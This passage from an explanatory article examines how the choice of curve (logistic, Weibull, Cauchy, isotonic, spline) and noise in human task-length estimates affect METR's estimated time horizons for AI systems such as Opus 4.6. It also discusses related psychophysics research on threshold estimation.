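Failures on long tasks can distort a fit in the opposite direction. *How to game the METR plot*, a post on LessWrong, notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, yet its 50% horizon was 59 minutes. It failed every task between two and four hours, which pulled the curve below the observed pass rates on shorter tasks. But the post counts only six tasks in that two-to-four-hour range, most of them cybersecurity contests. A system with a 40% chance of passing each would fail all six about 5% of the time if the results were independent, and more often if the tasks all required the same skill. The poor fit may therefore come from the choice of tasks as much as from the logistic shape.

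### Other curves for the same record

METR refitted its data with about a dozen alternatives, most of them designed to be less sensitive to failures on easy tasks:

- A reliability ceiling multiplies the logistic curve by 0.995, which amounts to a fixed lapse rate of 0.5%. METR based it loosely on research that found people fail trivial tasks once in 100 to 200 attempts.
- The Cauchy curve, ½ + arctan(z)/π, approaches its limits much more slowly. Where a logistic curve predicts 99.9% success, a Cauchy curve that is equally steep at its midpoint predicts 94%.
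- The Weibull curve comes from survival analysis and treats failing a task as a death. The chance of surviving a task of length t is e^(−(t/s)^κ), where s sets the time scale and κ the shape. Unlike the logistic curve, it isn't symmetric on a logarithmic scale.
- Least squares keeps the logistic or Cauchy shape but minimises squared errors instead of maximising the likelihood. The squared error on a task can't exceed 1, however confident the prediction was, whereas the penalty for an "impossible" failure in the log-likelihood has no limit.
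- Splines, local regression, rolling averages and isotonic regression let the data determine most of the shape.

For Opus 4.6, estimates from the reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and about 2 for the 80% horizon. Most of these methods lowered the 50% horizons of recent systems, by up to 35%, and many raised the 80% horizons, by up to 100%. Estimates for other systems generally changed less.

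METR's noise-corrected figures imply that the ceiling lowered Opus 4.6's 50% horizon only to about 11 hours, whereas removing the short failures had lowered it to 9. The lapse rate of 0.5% may have been too small. Wichmann and Hill's simulations support estimating the rate from the data instead of fixing it in advance, and METR's many short tasks should make that possible.

Testing the curves on held-out tasks doesn't establish which one is right. METR found that the shared-slope logistic predicted best, but local regression, the Weibull curve and most of the other logistic fits did about equally well. Curves that agree closely where there are many tasks can still cross 50% at different task lengths if the crossings are near the edge of the data.

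This also limits an older, more reassuring result. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2005), in *Sampling Plans for Fitting the Psychometric Function*, found in simulations that fitting a curve of the wrong form misestimates every parameter except the threshold. This is expected for a subject like A, with trials on both sides of the 50% point. The result is less reassuring for Opus 4.6, or for anyone who needs an 80% threshold, which depends on the slope.

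### What a Weibull fit can't reveal

Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a fitted Weibull curve alone can't show that an AI system's risk of failure per minute falls as a task goes on. A fitted κ below 1 would mean this if all tasks were alike, and analysts may be tempted to interpret it as a fact about how AI systems work.

Suppose half of all tasks have a constant failure rate of 2 per hour and the other half a constant rate of 0.2. The average pass rate is 48% for one-hour tasks and 34% for two-hour tasks. These averages imply that a system that survives the first hour has a 72% chance of surviving the second, so the failure rate appears to fall even though it is constant within each task. This happens because most attempts at the riskier tasks have failed by the end of the first hour, so the surviving attempts are mainly at the safer ones.

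Zhao shows that repeated runs of the same task can help separate the two explanations, because they reveal how much tasks differ. His reanalysis of METR's runs gave no clear support for a falling risk, but it relies on assumptions that can't be checked against the data. For example, it assumes that a four-hour task is the same process as a two-hour task, only run for longer.

### Isotonic regression

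Isotonic regression assumes only that the pass rate never rises with difficulty. Wherever a level has a higher pass rate than the next easier one, the analyst merges the two and gives both their combined rate, repeating this until no rise remains.

For the strong subject with one failure at level 1, the raw pass rates are 90%, 100%, 100%, 90% and 60%. Isotonic regression merges levels 1 and 2 at 95%, which is still below level 3, so it merges all three at 97% (29 passes in 30). The estimates for levels 4 and 5 stay at 90% and 60%, so the lapse affects only the easy levels. The fitted rate never falls to 50%, so we can conclude only that the threshold is probably above level 5. For subject A, whose pass rates already fall at every step, isotonic regression returns the raw proportions.

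In *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons*, Gulyas (2026) found that isotonic regression predicted held-out results better than METR's logistic curve. He used five-fold cross-validation on 18 AI systems, fitting each curve to four fifths of the data, predicting the remaining fifth, and repeating until every fifth had been predicted. The Brier score (the average squared error of the predicted probabilities) fell from 0.1212 to 0.1115, or 8%. The log loss, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, fell only from 0.376 to 0.368.

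METR's own comparison didn't favour isotonic regression. One possible reason is that METR held out whole families of similar tasks. If close relatives of a held-out task remain in the fitting data, a flexible curve can predict that task well from them, even if it doesn't describe tasks of that length in general. Gulyas also compared isotonic regression with METR's separate logistic fits, not with the shared-slope version that had predicted best. His results give good reason to doubt the exact logistic shape, but they aren't strong enough to establish a replacement.

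However, an isotonic curve falls in steps, so a few changed results can make its 50% crossing jump. Gulyas reduces the jumps by refitting the curve to many resampled datasets and using the median curve. The error of an isotonic estimate also shrinks with the cube root of the sample size instead of the square root, so halving it takes eight times as much data instead of four. The ordinary bootstrap fails for such estimates, so Gulyas draws smaller resamples of size n^(2/3), which would be about 37 for 228 observations.

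Nguyen and Fithian relaxed the logistic shape in a way that needs less data from each system. They fitted one smooth, monotone conversion from human time to AI difficulty and shared it, together with the slope, across all 26 systems. This predicted held-out results better than the shared-slope logistic curve, whereas METR's separate splines had not. It seems that the relation between difficulty and log time departs from a straight line in a similar way for all the systems, and that one system's results are too few to show how.

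### A curve that rises and then falls

Both logistic and isotonic fits fail if performance rises over part of the range and falls over another. Chopin, Szinte and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of methods for quick estimation of psychometric thresholds*, studied this problem with simulated tests of depth vision. An observer chooses the closer of two stimuli. The cue is disparity, the difference between the two eyes' views, measured in seconds of arc. Very small disparities are invisible, but some people also lose the sense of depth when the disparity is too large. As disparity increases, their performance rises from 50% to a peak and then falls back towards 50%.

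The simulations compared six ways of choosing trials. In the method of constant stimuli, the experimenter fixes the levels in advance, here nine disparities between 1 and 3,000 seconds of arc. The other five are Bayesian adaptive methods, which update a posterior after every answer and use it to choose the next level. ZEST tests at the posterior mean of the threshold. Psi chooses the level expected to most reduce uncertainty about the curve. Psi-marginal considers only uncertainty about the threshold, psi-grid narrows its search as answers arrive, and psi-marg-grid does both.

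Each method used 60, 90 or 120 trials, with 2,000 repetitions for each of 13 true thresholds. Each method had two versions, one that assumed performance only rises and one that allowed a later fall. For observers who guessed on every trial, a "miss" was a result that indicated measurable depth vision.

| Simulated observer | Method assumes performance only rises | Method allows a later fall |
|---|---|---|
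| Performance only rises | Median bias below 1% for adaptive methods, above 3.5% for constant stimuli | Median bias below 5% for all |
| Performance rises, then falls | Median bias above 4,000% for all | Median bias below 5% for all |
| Answers at random | Missed in at most 1.1% of tests | Missed in 56% to 63% of tests with constant stimuli, 21% to 34% with psi and psi-grid, and about 4% (60 trials) to 0.15% (120 trials) with the others |

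The bias above 4,000% arises because the fit treats wrong answers at large disparities as evidence that the observer can't see depth at all. Someone with a true threshold of 20 seconds of arc can then get an estimate above 1,300. Chopin and colleagues capped all estimates at 1,300, the point at which they class a person as stereoblind. If every estimate had hit the cap, the average bias over their range of thresholds would have been about 4,400%, so the methods failed almost completely. The exact size of the bias depends mainly on the cap, and running more trials made little difference.

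Letting the fitted curve fall as well as rise fixed the bias but made random answers harder to recognise, probably because a more flexible curve can fit a peak to a lucky run of correct answers. Psi-marginal and psi-marg-grid did best overall. With 120 trials, allowing a fall made them no worse when performance only rose, and half of their threshold estimates lay within a range of about 15% of the true value.

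The study compares ways of choosing trials and doesn't test fitted curves against raw proportions. The method of constant stimuli also ended in a fitted curve, so its poor results don't count against reporting pass rates. A plot of the pass rates at its nine levels could have shown the fall that the monotonic fits missed. The final estimates also came from different procedures (a best fit for constant stimuli and a posterior mean for the adaptive methods), so the choice of trials may not explain the whole gap between the methods.

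Another caveat is that every fit fixed the lapse rate at 1.75%, while the simulated rates varied from 0.5% to 3.5%. Chopin and colleagues acknowledge that the method of constant stimuli would have shown less bias with a free lapse rate, but argue that the extra parameter would have given it an unfair advantage. Wichmann and Hill's rule is that a fixed rate is safe if it is within one percentage point of the true rate, which holds for two thirds of the simulated range. The simulated falls also had exactly the form that the flexible versions assumed, which may not be true of real observers.

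### When the difficulty scale is wrong

A curve can also have the wrong shape because tasks are labeled with the wrong difficulty level. Suppose that at each nominal level of subject A's test, half the tasks are really one level easier and half are one level harder. At level 2, A's expected pass rate falls from 92% to 80%, the average of the rates at levels 1 and 3. At level 4, it rises from 16% to 31%. The fitted slope drops from 2.09 to 1.26, and the 80% threshold drops from 2.54 to 2.11. The 50% threshold barely changes because it is near the middle of the test.

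When a strong subject's 50% threshold is near the edge of the test, the flatter curve also moves the threshold outwards. The longest measured task times are more likely to be too high than too low, because overestimation helped make them the longest. Both effects make the best systems' estimated 50% horizons too long.

METR's task lengths are very noisy. Using tasks that several people had completed, METR estimated that about 80% of individual times were within a factor of three of the true length. For a task with four successful times, the geometric mean would be within a factor of about 1.6 about 80% of the time. Experts' guesses are noisier, with the factor of four mentioned earlier.

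Capping every task length at eight hours lowered recent systems' 50% horizons by 10 to 15%. Some horizons remained above eight hours, so a few tasks with greatly overestimated lengths can't fully explain the long horizons.

The correction for noise described earlier is called simulation-extrapolation (SIMEX). If m is the variance of the added noise as a multiple of what is already there, METR fits

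horizon with added noise / original horizon = e^(cm)

to the results from 200 noisier datasets at each value of m, and then sets m to −1 to estimate the horizon with no noise. For Opus 4.6's standard logistic fit, doubling the noise variance raised the 50% horizon by about 56% on average, so removing the noise should divide it by 1.56, which is the 36% cut reported earlier. The "before" figures for the other curves in the table are worked back from METR's percentages.

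| Curve for Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 12 hours | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Logistic with 99.5% ceiling | About 11.2 hours | 7 hours 4 minutes |
| Logistic with shared slope | About 8.4 hours | 7 hours 51 minutes |
| Weibull | About 11.2 hours | 6 hours 49 minutes |

As with the separate and shared slopes compared earlier, the curves agree much better after the correction. METR says the correction could lower Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 25 to 40% under the current logistic model. But adding as much noise as the data already contain sometimes had no effect on the horizon and sometimes more than doubled it. METR can't rule out a true reduction from 0 to 60%. For systems before Claude Opus 4.5, noise hardly affected the 50% horizons, but it consistently made the 80% horizons too short.

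SIMEX corrects random errors in human time, but not differences between what is hard for people and what is hard for AI systems. On Nguyen and Fithian's curve, going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases, and timing people more accurately wouldn't change that.

### Inside METR's intervals

METR responds to most of these concerns by saying that reasonable alternatives generally give estimates within its published intervals, which often extend by a factor of two in each direction. An interval of that width around 12 hours would run from 6 to 24 hours and include most of the alternative estimates for Opus 4.6.

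The reply is a fair defence of the intervals, but a weaker one of the 12-hour estimate. Every bootstrap refit uses the same logistic shape and the same recorded task lengths, so the intervals don't account for errors in either. Wichmann and Hill cite a rule of thumb that an estimate's bias should be less than a quarter of its standard deviation. If the interval extends a factor of two each way, the bias should be less than about 9%. If the true horizon were 8 hours, the 12-hour estimate would be off by more than one standard deviation. Since most of the alternatives lower the recent 50% horizons, the interval should probably extend further down than up.

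An error of this size matters less for the trend. If horizons double every four months, a factor of 1.5 equals a little over two months of progress. A METR employee, replying in a personal capacity to *How to game the METR plot*, replaced the logistic curve with a straight line and still found exponential growth, though some of the fits were very bad.
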